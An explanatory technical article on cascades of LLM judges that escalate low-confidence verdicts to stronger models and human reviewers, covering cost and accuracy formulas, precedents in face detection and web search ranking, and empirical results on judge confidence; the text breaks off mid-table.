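# Cascades from cheap language model judges to stronger models and human reviewers

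## How a cascade of judges works

A judge cascade grades the output of AI systems with a series of increasingly expensive graders. A cheap language model grades every case, and its verdict stands if it is confident. Otherwise, the case goes to a stronger, more expensive model and, if doubt remains, to a person. The method is worthwhile when most cases are easy and the cheap model's confidence separates the easy cases from the hard ones. How well its confidence does this depends heavily on the task.

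An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers turned to such judges because older automatic metrics are of little use for chatbot answers. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, but a good answer can usually be worded in many ways.

### What an LLM judge decides

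In a pairwise preference task, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one test item from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the study that established LLM judges as practical evaluators, chatbots had to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Comparing pairs becomes laborious with many systems, since ten chatbots make 45 pairs per question, so many evaluators grade one answer at a time instead. They give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and the judge returns pass or fail on each. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used this format for chemistry answers and for chatbots' replies to health questions. In a factuality task, the judge also receives a piece of evidence and decides whether it supports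 the answer.

Human raters can do all of this, and researchers still measure LLM judges against them, but people cost much more. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that three raters who each spend a minute on an item at $12 an hour cost $0.60. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6 did the same job in that study for about $0.017. The ratio is larger for short comments. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a label cost $0.083 from people and $0.001 from GPT-5.2. Experts cost far more. The 51 lawyers who supplied about 3,000 judgments for *JudgmentBench* (2026) spent 242 hours, time worth an estimated $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. A developer who needs a million comparisons, the scale that Jung, Brahman and Choi imagine in *Trust or Escalate* (2024), would pay $600,000 even at $0.60 each.

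The substitution is defensible because the model's judgements agree with those of human labellers. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers on 85% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, while the labellers agreed with one another on 81%.

A strong judge is still not cheap at scale. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, put GPT-6 at about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, which an operator must pay again for every new version of the system under test. They compared it with TypeSafe's Jev, a decision model, which returns probabilities over a set of permitted answers and writes no text. Jev's verdicts cost $0.044 per 1,000, about 277 times less. On ordinary preference and factuality tasks, Jev came within about three points of GPT-6's accuracy. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work something out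 before it can grade. An operator who sends everything to GPT-6 to avoid that loss also pays 277 times as much for the ordinary tasks that Jev judges nearly as well.

### One case, step by step

Suppose a museum wants to check its chatbot's answers against its web page. A visitor asks how late the museum is open on Thursday, and the chatbot replies that it closes at 8 pm. The page lists a normal closing time of 6 pm, extended to 8 pm on Thursdays in summer. Does the page support the answer?

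The first judge, the cheapest model in the chain, receives every case, including this one. It returns a verdict, here "supported", and a confidence, a number meant to be higher when the verdict is more likely to be right. With a decision model, the confidence is usually the probability of the winning answer, here 0.72. The pipeline compares the confidence with a threshold the operator set beforehand, say 0.90. If the confidence is at or above the threshold, the verdict is final and the case is a kept case. This one falls below the threshold, so it becomes an escalated case and goes to the fallback judge, the stronger and more expensive model.

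The fallback judge reads the same question, answer and page, in most designs without seeing the first verdict. It returns "not supported" with a confidence of 0.81, which is below its own threshold of, say, 0.85. The case therefore moves up again, to a human reviewer, who looks up the month of the visit and decides. If the visitor had asked about Monday and the chatbot had replied 6 pm, the first judge might well have returned "supported" at 0.98, and the case would have ended there at a tiny fraction of the cost.

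Jung and colleagues write the same procedure formally. A judge *f* with a confidence measure *c* gives the verdict *f*(*x*) on a case *x* if *c*(*x*) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold, and gives no verdict otherwise. The cascade runs such judges in order, starting with the cheapest, and stops at the first whose confidence reaches its own λ. If none does, the models leave the case undecided, and a pipeline with a human stage sends it to a person. A stage's escalation rate is the share of cases it passes on, and coverage is the share that models decide without a person.

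With a lower threshold, the cheap judge decides more cases, which costs less but makes less reliable verdicts final. Operators usually choose the threshold using a calibration set, a sample of labelled cases from the same workload, but they can also calculate it from how much a wrong verdict costs compared with a second opinion.

Some cascades let a case skip a stage. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) estimate each model's probability of being right and how uncertain that estimate is. If the probability is low, the case goes to the larger model. If the uncertainty is high, it goes straight to a human expert, even from the first stage, which avoids paying for the larger model on cases neither model can handle.

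### Routers and panels

A router is similar to a cascade, but it picks one judge for each case before any judge has seen it. According to Moslem and Kelleher's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a router usually decides from the query alone, while a cascade decides after a model has responded. RouteLLM, one of the routers they describe, estimates from the query how likely a strong model is to beat a weak one, then sends the query to one of them.

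A router runs only one judge per case, but it has to predict how hard the case is before any judge has tried it. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, point out that its choice is also final. In a cascade, every case must start with the first model and move up in order, even when it is plainly too hard for that model. Dekoninck and colleagues propose a hybrid that decides after each answer which model to run next, if any.

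A panel, or jury, runs every judge on every case and combines the results, so it saves no money on easy cases. The usual method, described in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), is to use three or more judges and take a majority vote for yes-or-no questions and an average for scores. The extra verdicts are meant to cancel out the judges' mistakes, which works only if the judges make different ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on three tasks that involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Judging by their errors, the 32 models were worth about two independent votes. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found no panel that was significantly more accurate than its best member. Overlapping mistakes also hurt a cascade, because a fallback cannot correct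 an error it shares with the first judge, but the cascade at least does not pay for a second verdict on every case.

### What two judges cost and what they get right

Write c₁ for the first judge's price per case, c₂ for the fallback's, and e for the escalation rate. Every case costs c₁, and a share e of them costs c₂ on top:

cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

The natural rival is to skip the first judge and send everything to the fallback, at c₂ a case. The cascade is cheaper when c₁ + e × c₂ is less than c₂. Dividing by c₂ gives the condition that Ahuja (2026) derives in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*:

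e < 1 − c₁/c₂

If the first judge costs a twentieth as much as the fallback, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of cases. This limit falls as the prices get closer. In an example from *Conformal Cascade* (2026), the two models cost 1 and 2.7, so the break-even escalation rate is 63%. If the first model decides 80% of cases, the average cost is 1.54, which is 43% less than using the stronger model alone.

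The first judge's price, c₁, has to include the cost of obtaining the confidence. A common method is to ask the same model several times and measure how often its answers agree, and five samples make c₁ five times as large. The fallback's price should be the average over the escalated cases, which can be more expensive than the rest. In one test, Li, Miao and colleagues escalated 31.5% of pairs and spent 41.4% of what GPT-6 would have cost on all of them.

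Accuracy has an identity just as short. On escalated cases the cascade's final verdict is the fallback's verdict, so the cascade and the fallback alone score the same there and those cases drop out of the comparison. Any difference comes from the kept cases. If k is the kept share (1 − e), a₁ the first judge's accuracy on kept cases, and a₂ the accuracy the fallback would have had on those same cases, then:

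cascade accuracy − fallback accuracy = k × (a₁ − a₂)

The identity assumes that the fallback would return the same verdict on a case whether it received the case through the cascade or directly. Judges are a little noisy, though. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of the same OpenAI model agreed on only 71 of 82 cases. In a live system, the equality therefore holds on average but not exactly.

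Suppose we have 1,000 cases with trusted labels, such as the majority vote of several careful annotators. The first judge costs 1 unit per case and would get 850 right if it judged them all. The fallback costs 20 units per case and would get 930 right. This price gap is modest by current standards. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparisons, the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. At the chosen threshold, the first judge keeps 700 cases and gets 665 right. It escalates the other 300, and the fallback gets 252 of those right.

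The cascade is therefore right on 665 + 252 = 917 cases, or 91.7%. It costs 1,000 units for the first judge and 300 × 20 = 6,000 for the fallback, or 7,000 in total. The fallback alone would cost 20,000, so the cascade costs 35% as much and is 1.3 percentage points less accurate.

The 13 lost cases are all among the 700 kept ones. The fallback is right on 930 cases overall and on 252 of the escalated ones, so it would have been right on 678 of the kept ones, compared with the first judge's 665. The identity gives the same loss of 1.3 points, from 0.7 × (95.0% − 96.9%). Neither calculation uses the first judge's overall total of 850 correct cases. A judge that got the same 665 kept cases right but did much worse on the other 300 would give the cascade the same accuracy. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for question answering, where the best cascade began with a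 405-billion-parameter Llama model, although that model on its own did strictly worse than the 70-billion-parameter version.

The fallback is right on 93% of all cases but on only 84% of the 300 it receives, because cases that leave the first judge unsure tend to be hard for other judges too. Ahuja's error formula uses the same fallback error rate for every case, an assumption he states openly. For this example, it predicts 35 errors among the kept cases and 21 (7% of 300) among the escalated ones, for an accuracy of 94.4%. The actual accuracy is 91.7%. Planning a cascade from each judge's overall accuracy leads to the same overestimate.

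Published results follow the same pattern. On 4,850 test items, Li, Miao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.9 would keep 3,744 of Jev's verdicts. Jev scored 94.7% on those kept items and GPT-6 scored 94.4%, while GPT-6 scored only 75.0% on the other 1,106. The identity gives the cascade a gain of about 0.2 points (77% of the items times 0.3 points), in line with the reported 90.2% for the cascade and 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. A cascade can beat its fallback, but only through kept cases that the first judge gets right and the fallback would have got wrong.

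In the same example, a router that could identify the 300 hard cases in advance would cost 6,700 units, because those cases would skip the first judge. The cascade costs only 300 units more, and it also provides the first judge's verdict and confidence on every hard case. A panel of the two judges would cost 21,000 units and would need a rule for cases on which they disagree. If measuring confidence required five samples from the first judge, the cascade's cost would rise from 7,000 to 11,000 units, more than half the cost of using the fallback alone.

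### Adding people

Suppose the operator now gives the fallback a threshold too. The fallback keeps 220 of the 300 cases it receives, judging 198 of them correctly, and sends the other 80 to human reviewers. A reviewer costs 500 units a case, 25 times as much as the fallback, which is similar to the 35-fold gap between human raters and a GPT-6 judge. The reviewers are right on 72 of the 80 cases, whereas the fallback would have been right on 54.

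| Stage | Cases seen | Cost in units | Cases decided | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 665 |
| Fallback judge | 300 | 6,000 | 220 | 198 |
| Human reviewers | 80 | 40,000 | 80 | 72 |
| Whole cascade | 1,000 | 47,000 | 1,000 | 935 |

The cascade reaches 93.5% accuracy with 92% coverage and costs 47,000 units. Sending all 1,000 cases to reviewers would cost 500,000 units, and the accuracy would depend on how well they judge ordinary cases. They are wrong on 8 of the 80 hardest cases, so presumably they err less often on the rest.

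Human reviewers see 8% of the cases but account for 85% of the cost. Adding the second judge to the first brings 67 more correct verdicts for 6,000 units, about 90 units each. Adding the reviewers brings 18 more for 40,000 units, about 2,200 each. The fallback alone was right on 930 cases for 20,000 units. The full cascade gets only five more right and costs more than twice as much. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. It probably isn't for a weekly comparison of two chatbot versions, but it may be for a check on medical advice.

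Of the 65 verdicts that are still wrong, 8 come from the reviewers, 22 from the fallback and 35 from the first judge. The first judge's 35 errors had confidence above the threshold, so they never reached the fallback or a reviewer. Hiring better reviewers would therefore not correct any of them. The fallback would have corrected at least 13, since it errs on only 22 of the 700 cases the first judge kept.

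## Earlier cascades in face detection and web search

Engineers built cascades for other tasks long before language models could act as judges. The best known is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, by Viola and Jones (2001). About ten years later, web search researchers developed a version for ranking pages. Both designs save computation by doing little work on easy cases, much as a judge cascade saves money. But the rules for which cases can leave early differ from those in a judge cascade, so errors build up differently.

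### A detector that mostly throws windows away

The detector checks small square windows of an image, at many positions and sizes, and decides whether each one contains a face. Very few do. In the standard test set of 130 images with 507 faces, the detector checked 75,081,800 windows, about 148,000 for every face. The journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), explains more fully how it checks so many.

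For each window, the detector computes features, which are brightness comparisons. A typical feature adds up the pixel values in one rectangle and subtracts the sum for the rectangle next to it. A precomputed table, the integral image, stores at every point the sum of all pixel values above and to the left, so finding the sum for a rectangle of any size takes four look-ups.

A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 such features. AdaBoost, a learning algorithm that combines many weak rules into a strong one, selects a few of these features. In each round it picks the feature that best separates faces from non-faces, then gives the examples that feature got wrong more weight in the next round. The selected features vote, with more weight for the more accurate ones, and the classifier labels the window a face if the votes in favour reach half the total weight. The first feature AdaBoost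 picked compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

A single classifier with 200 features found 95% of the faces and raised a false alarm on one non-face window in 14,084. Over 75 million windows, that rate would produce about 5,300 false alarms, or 41 per image. Viola and Jones put the rate a practical detector needs closer to one in a million. Adding features would lower the rate but require more computation on every window.

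The face detector splits the work into stages. Each stage is a small boosted classifier that either rejects an image window for good or passes it to the next stage, and only a window that passes every stage counts as a face. The first stage has two features and takes about 60 processor instructions. It rejects about half of the non-faces and passes close to 100% of the faces. The second has ten features and rejects 80% of the non-faces.

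Let dᵢ be the share of faces reaching stage i that the stage passes, and fᵢ the share of non-faces reaching it that it wrongly passes. For a cascade of K stages, the overall detection rate D and false-positive rate F are products:

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

The rules hold whether or not the stages err independently, because each rate refers only to the windows that reach that stage. With ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces, D is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9, and F is 0.30¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A classifier that passes 30% of non-faces would be useless by itself, but ten in a row are enough if none of them loses many faces. If each stage passed 95% of faces instead of 99%, the ten together would find only about 60%.

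The finished detector has 38 stages and 6,060 features. To keep 90% of the faces through 38 stages, the average stage has to pass about 99.7% of the faces it sees. The average computation per window follows from the share pᵢ of windows that each stage passes and the number nᵢ of features it computes:

features per window = n₁ + p₁ × n₂ + p₁ × p₂ × n₃ + …

This extends the cost formula of the two-judge cascade, c₁ + e × c₂, to more stages. Faces are so rare that pᵢ is practically the false-positive rate. At the quoted rejection rates, the first three stages (the third has 25 features) use an average of 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 25 = 9.5 features per window. The measured average on the test images was 8 over all 38 stages, so those windows were presumably a little easier to reject than the quoted rates imply. The 2001 version of the detector, which had 6,061 features and a slightly different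 first stage, averaged 10.

This design was meant to make detection fast. On a 700 MHz desktop processor, the detector processed a 384 by 288 pixel image in about 0.067 seconds, roughly 15 times faster than the detector of Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, which was probably the fastest until then. That earlier system was already a two-stage cascade, in which a fast neural network selected candidate regions for a slower, more accurate one.

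To check that the cascade's speed did not reduce its accuracy, Viola and Jones trained two small detectors, a single classifier with 200 features and a cascade of ten stages with 20 features each. Their accuracy was about the same, and the cascade was almost ten times faster.

### Lowering thresholds so that faces survive

AdaBoost tries to minimise errors overall. A cascade stage needs something more lopsided, since a false alarm at stage 3 will probably fail one of the 35 stages after it, while a face rejected at stage 3 is gone. The remedy in the face detector is to lower the threshold, the total of votes a window needs in order to pass. A lower threshold lets through more faces and more non-faces. (In a judge cascade, lowering the threshold has the opposite effect and sends fewer cases on.)

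The cascade is trained one stage at a time. The designer sets a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-positive rate for each stage, and a false-positive target for the whole cascade. The program then adds a feature to the current stage, retrains it, and lowers its threshold until the cascade so far keeps the required share of faces on a separate validation set. If too many non-faces still get through, it adds another feature and repeats these steps. Once the stage meets both limits, the program runs the cascade on images without faces and uses the false alarms as the non-face examples for training the next stage. Training stops when the whole cascade meets its false-positive target.

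Each stage therefore trains on non-face windows that every earlier stage wrongly accepted as faces. These false alarms came from about 350 million windows in 9,500 images without faces, and each stage used at most 6,000 of them. Later stages have a harder task, so at the same detection rate they let through a larger share of non-faces, and most need far more features. A fallback judge likewise gets harder cases than the judge before it.

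Viola and Jones acknowledged limitations in their scheme. They did not know whether AdaBoost's theoretical guarantees still hold when the threshold is lowered, and they chose the number of features in the first seven stages partly by hand to save training time. In principle, one could choose the number of stages, their sizes and all the thresholds together to minimise computation, but they called finding that optimum "a tremendously difficult problem". *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* addresses AdaBoost's mismatch with the cascade by using a variant that aims for very high detection rates rather than low overall error.

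Their results also show that later stages cannot recover a face that an earlier stage has rejected. To plot detection against false alarms, they varied the threshold of the last stage. Even when that stage passed every window, the detector could find only the faces that the previous 37 stages had let through. To find more, they had to loosen earlier stages, in effect deleting the last ones. The detector found 91.4% of the 507 faces in the test set with 50 false alarms, 93.9% with 167, and 94.1% with 422, so accepting the last 255 false alarms gained only one more face. It usually missed faces with covered eyes but usually found those with covered mouths, which fits with the first two features using the eye region.

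Viola and Jones trained three similar face detectors and kept a detection only if at least two agreed. At 50 false alarms, this raised the detection rate only from 91.4% to 92.1%, because the three detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

### Tuning the whole cascade at once

Setting a target for every stage gives a working detector, but not necessarily the one that needs the least computation. *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (Pang, Cao and Li, 2015) reviews a decade of attempts to improve on this. Luo jointly adjusted all the thresholds of a finished cascade. WaldBoost took its thresholds from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which stops collecting evidence once the evidence is strong enough for one side. BoostChain and the soft cascade carried each stage's score forward so that later stages could build on it.

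Their own method, iCascade, minimises computation directly. It starts from a large boosted classifier with T features, already trained, and looks for the best place to split it. Suppose the voting weights sum to 1, each feature votes for or against "face", and the classifier answers "face" if the weighted total is above zero. After the first r features, which hold 0.6 of the weight, a window's total is −0.45. The remaining features hold 0.4, so even if they all voted "face", the total would reach only −0.05. The cascade can therefore reject the window after r features and give the same result as the full classifier.

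If a cut after r of T features rejects a share p of the non-face windows, the cascade computes an average of roughly p × r + (1 − p) × T features per non-face window, ignoring the small amount of computation for the check. With 200 features and a cut after 10 that rejects 90% of these windows, that is 9 + 20 = 29 features instead of 200. Cutting too early rejects too few windows, and cutting too late computes unnecessary features for every window. Pang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one best cut, assuming that p rises with r but ever more slowly. They then cut the remainder again, and so on. Each new cut makes the best position for an earlier cut come sooner, so that stage gets smaller. Tuning the stages one after another without revisiting earlier ones would miss this. A further step adjusts the stage thresholds, though they concede that it does not find the global optimum.

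Language model cascades have the same tuning problem, with prices in place of feature counts, but the early-rejection argument does not apply to them. That argument works because the stages are parts of a single classifier, so the first votes limit the final total. A first judge and a fallback judge are separate models, so the first judge's output does not limit what the fallback would decide. An operator has to use labelled cases to estimate how often the two would differ.

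### Cheap features first in web search

A search engine similarly has to choose a few good results from an enormous collection in a fraction of a second. Rankers score a page on features such as whether it contains the query's words, whether they appear as a phrase, and the page's editorial quality. More features generally give better rankings, but some take much longer to compute than others.

*A Cascade Ranking Model For Efficient Ranked Retrieval* (Wang, Lin and Metzler, 2011) arranges rankers in stages. Features that are quick to compute score a long list of candidates, the weakest candidates drop out, and slower features rescore the rest. As in face detection, a boosting algorithm builds the cascade, but here it optimises a single objective that combines ranking quality with the time taken. According to *Efficient Cost-Aware Cascade Ranking in Multi-Stage Retrieval* (Chen, Gallagher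 and colleagues, 2017), the algorithm adds one single-feature ranker per stage, in order of how much each improves the ranking relative to the computation it needs. Each stage adds to a document's score, so the results of earlier stages are reused.

The page for Ivory, *A Hadoop toolkit for web-scale information retrieval research*, lists the ranking quality from those experiments, measured in NDCG. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top. AdaRank is a boosted ranker that doesn't account for running time. Feature pruning is an earlier method that saves time by dropping features, and the baseline is a simple word-matching formula.

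| Collection | Queries | Baseline | AdaRank | Feature pruning | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT10g | 50 | 0.341 | 0.355 | 0.349 | 0.356 |
| GOV2 | 75 | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| ClueWeb | 25 | 0.275 | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.306 |

The cascade matched AdaRank on two collections, came slightly behind on the third, and beat feature pruning on all three. With so few queries, differences of a few thousandths mean little. The table does support the conclusion that computing the computationally demanding features only for documents that passed the earlier stages barely reduced quality.

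The 2011 algorithm cannot use gradient-boosted decision trees, which by 2017 were widely considered the best rankers for web search. Chen and colleagues therefore accounted for computation when selecting features. Their selection model is trained with a penalty for each feature it uses, equal to the computation the feature requires times the size of its weight, times a constant λ. A large λ leaves a few features that need little computation, suitable for the first stage, and smaller values give larger sets for later stages. Any ranker, tree-based or not, can then be trained on the selected features. A slow feature takes less total computation in a late stage, when few documents remain, but a useful feature computed early can be reused in every later stage, so it isn't obvious where each belongs. Wang's *Learning to Efficiently Rank* (2012) also describes a cascade that meets a fixed time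 limit by cutting both documents and features.

This design is now common. Grantome's summary of the project behind the 2011 paper mentions a very similar architecture at Microsoft's Bing. In a typical system today, the first stage looks up the query's words in an index, or compares vectors representing the query and documents, and returns perhaps a thousand candidates. A larger neural network then reorders the candidates by scoring each against the query, and some systems finish with a language model that reranks the top few. The computation needed for features still matters. *Cost efficiency trade offs for neural cascade rankers in web search* describes two small neural networks in sequence, the first scoring all documents on a reduced set of features and the second scoring the best of them on the full set.

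Search cascades usually pass on a fixed number of documents, the top k, regardless of the ranker's confidence. The amount of computation per query is therefore known in advance, unlike with a confidence threshold. An evaluation team with 1,000 cases and money for 200 fallback verdicts could likewise escalate the 200 cases where its first judge is least confident. Early mistakes also matter less in web search than in face detection. A relevant page dropped at the first stage cannot be recovered, but most queries have other relevant pages, so the user may not notice.

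### Letting either answer leave early

The face detector can decide only "no face" early. A "face" verdict requires all 38 stages, which adds little computation overall because there are so few faces. In most judging tasks, the two verdicts are far more balanced. In the earlier example, the first judge costs 1 unit and the fallback 20. Suppose that 60% of the answers deserve a pass. If only a "fail" could be final at the first stage, nearly all the good answers would go to the fallback, and the average cost would be about 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 13 units per case, even if the first judge caught every bad answer. The cascade in that example cost 7 units because it could keep confident verdicts of both kinds.

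One-sided exits suit a judge that screens for something rare, such as chatbot replies that explain how to make a weapon. A cheap judge can clear the plainly harmless replies and send the rest to the next stage. It must almost never clear a harmful reply, just as the face detector's first stage had to almost never reject a face.

Cascades of image classifiers adopted two-sided exits before judge cascades did. *Sacrificing Accuracy for Reduced Computation* (Berestizshevsky and Even, 2018) traces its method to the 2001 face detector but stops on confidence instead of rejection, so an answer of any class can leave early. Confidence is the highest probability the network gives to any class. Each stage's threshold is the lowest value at which the answers above it are within a chosen tolerance of the highest accuracy that any threshold gives at that stage. The stages are successive parts of one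 network, so each continues from the previous one's work. On photographs of house numbers, the cascade needed less than half the computation of the full network, and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.6%.

In *Wisdom of Committees*, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) built cascades from separate, already trained image classifiers, showing that the stages need no special design. They used the same test, comparing the highest class probability with a threshold. The gap between the two most likely classes and the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) identified correct answers about as well. To set the thresholds, they tried many combinations on held-out labelled images and kept the one that best met a target for accuracy or computation. This is quick because the models' outputs can be stored and reused.

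The cascade matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier of the time, with 5.4 times less computation on average. In cascades of two models, accuracy rose with the first threshold and then levelled off, after which passing on more images added computation without improving accuracy. A judge cascade also depends on having a group of cases on which a second opinion makes no difference.

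With two-sided exits, the errors of the stages add up instead of multiplying. Each stage of the face detector removes some of the false alarms left by earlier stages, so a long chain of weak stages can end with very few. In a judge cascade, later stages cannot correct the errors in cases an earlier judge has already decided, so a long chain of weak judges does not reduce errors in the same way. Passing a case on does no harm in itself, because the next judge can still reach either verdict, whereas a face must pass all 38 stages of the detector and any of them can reject it.

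Most judge cascades also discard the first verdict when they escalate a case. The cascades in *Wisdom of Committees* averaged the predictions of all the models that had run so far, so the first model's prediction still affected the result for images sent to later models.

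## What the first judge must know about its own errors

A threshold separates the first judge's verdicts by confidence alone, so a judge cascade works only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the threshold would escalate cases effectively at random, and the cascade's accuracy would be the average of its two judges' accuracies, weighted by the share of cases each decides. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the first judge was right on 85%, the fallback on 93%, and the cascade escalated 30%. Random escalation would have given 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 93% = 87.4%. The cascade reached 91.7% at the same cost because the 300 escalated cases included 115 of the first judge's 150 errors.

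### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict from the judge has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every right verdict outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence carries no information about errors.

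Suppose a judge returns six verdicts. Four are right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two are wrong, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.60. Pairing each right verdict with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in seven of them (the exception is 0.70 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A threshold of 0.85 would keep three verdicts, all right, and escalate both errors and one right verdict.

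Calibration is a different property from AUROC. A judge is calibrated if its verdicts at confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other value. If all six confidences in the example were 0.2 lower, the calibration would change, but the AUROC would still be 0.875 and a threshold of 0.65 would keep the same three verdicts. A judge that was right on 55% of cases and always reported 0.55 would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct verdicts.

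The first judge's confidence scores need to be calibrated when an operator treats the threshold as a probability, for example by escalating every verdict that is less than 95% likely to be right. If the operator fits the threshold to labelled cases instead, the scores only need to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be right.

A high AUROC alone does not make a good first judge. AUROC compares a judge's right verdicts with its own errors, so it does not depend on how many errors there are. It also averages over all possible thresholds, while a cascade uses one.

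A decision model returns its confidence with the verdict. With a generative judge, the operator has to ask it to state a number, read the probability of the verdict's tokens, sample the judge repeatedly, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. These methods work better for some judges than for others. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that three Qwen3.5 models tended to give higher probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49.

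### Seventeen judges on the same cases

Li and colleagues examined whether a cheap judge's confidence shows when it is wrong. They compared Jev with sixteen other judges (fourteen generative models and two reward models) on 5,172 judgments. Most came from three public benchmarks. RewardBench supplied 1,500 pairs of answers to chat, safety and reasoning prompts. JudgeBench supplied 350 harder pairs on expert knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. HaluEval supplied 3,000 short answers, each with evidence that may or may not support it. The rest were 150 model replies to compare with a reference answer and 172 easy control cases.

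Every generative judge received the same instructions as Jev and had to return a verdict and a probability for each permitted label, without an explanation. The largest probability served as the confidence.

Jev's accuracy rose steeply with its confidence. Across the three benchmarks, it was right on 55.1% of the 214 items with confidence below 0.6, little better than a coin toss, and on 97.8% of the 2,332 items with confidence 1. GPT-6 was right on 69.6% and 97.8% of the same two groups. At confidence 1, both judges were right or both were wrong on all but two items, so escalating those items to GPT-6 would have barely changed accuracy.

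The AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.73 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is harder for a cascade that starts with Jev because Jev makes more errors there and its confidence is worse at separating them from its correct judgments. With each pair judged once, GPT-6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.907 on JudgeBench, against 0.745 for Jev's, so the stronger judge was also much better at recognizing its own errors.

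The type of question matters too. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested Jev on material in up to 47 language varieties and found that its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones more clearly on yes-or-no questions than on graded ratings. A threshold validated on yes-or-no questions therefore may not work for scores from one to five. Li and colleagues saw the AUROC fall when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, and it fell to 0.50 on long answers that came without evidence to check against.

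### Swapping the order of the answers

An operator can partly check, without labels, whether the first judge has low confidence when it makes errors. In a pairwise comparison, the operator shows the judge the two answers in one order and then in the other. If the judge prefers a different answer the second time, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, whichever answer is better. A useful first judge should have low confidence on such pairs.

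Jev's verdict changed on 95 pairs, which were 3.7% of the RewardBench pairs and 11.1% of the JudgeBench pairs. A threshold of 0.9 on its confidence in the original order would have escalated 92 of them. The verdict changed on 46% of the pairs with confidence below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs at 0.9 or above.

GPT-6's verdict changed on 23 pairs, and its original confidence was below 0.9 on all of them. But in Li and colleagues' data, 70% of the changed verdicts from Qwen3.5 27B, 64% of those from Gemini 3 Flash and 52% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro had an original confidence of at least 0.9.

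Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders corrects much of this. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first, but gives answer B a probability of 0.90 when B comes first, which leaves 0.10 for A. The average for A is (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525, so the pair goes to the fallback. On the preference pairs, averaging raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5 27B from 0.69 to 0.83 and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.82 to 0.91. Jev's AUROC was 0.86 with or without averaging. Averaging requires a second call to the first judge on every case, which doubles the term c₁ in the cost formula for any judge, though the added cost is trivial for Jev.

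The test has a blind spot, because a judge that is wrong in both orders passes it.

### Eight first judges with one fallback

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of first judge matters by pairing different judges with the same fallback, GPT-6. They chose each judge's threshold on 96 labelled pairs, taking the one that kept the most verdicts while staying within two points of GPT-6's accuracy. Then they applied the thresholds to 1,610 other pairs, 1,340 from RewardBench and 270 from JudgeBench. The judges saw every pair in both orders, except for Skywork, which scores each answer separately.

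Skywork-Reward-V2 8B is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to give each answer a single score. It does not output a probability, so the gap between the two answers' scores was used as the measure of confidence, with the threshold set at 4.

In the table, "accuracy" is the cascade's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in percentage points, and "fee" is the cascade's fee as a share of GPT-6's fee for judging every pair. The fees exclude the cost of hardware for the two Qwen models and Skywork, which ran locally.

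| First judge | RewardBench: kept | Accuracy | Fee | JudgeBench: kept | Accuracy | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75.2% | +1.27 | 27% | 35.2% | −0.74 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | −0.07 | 62% | 8.1% | −0.74 | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.8% | +1.19 | 16% | 63.3% | −7.41 | 39% |
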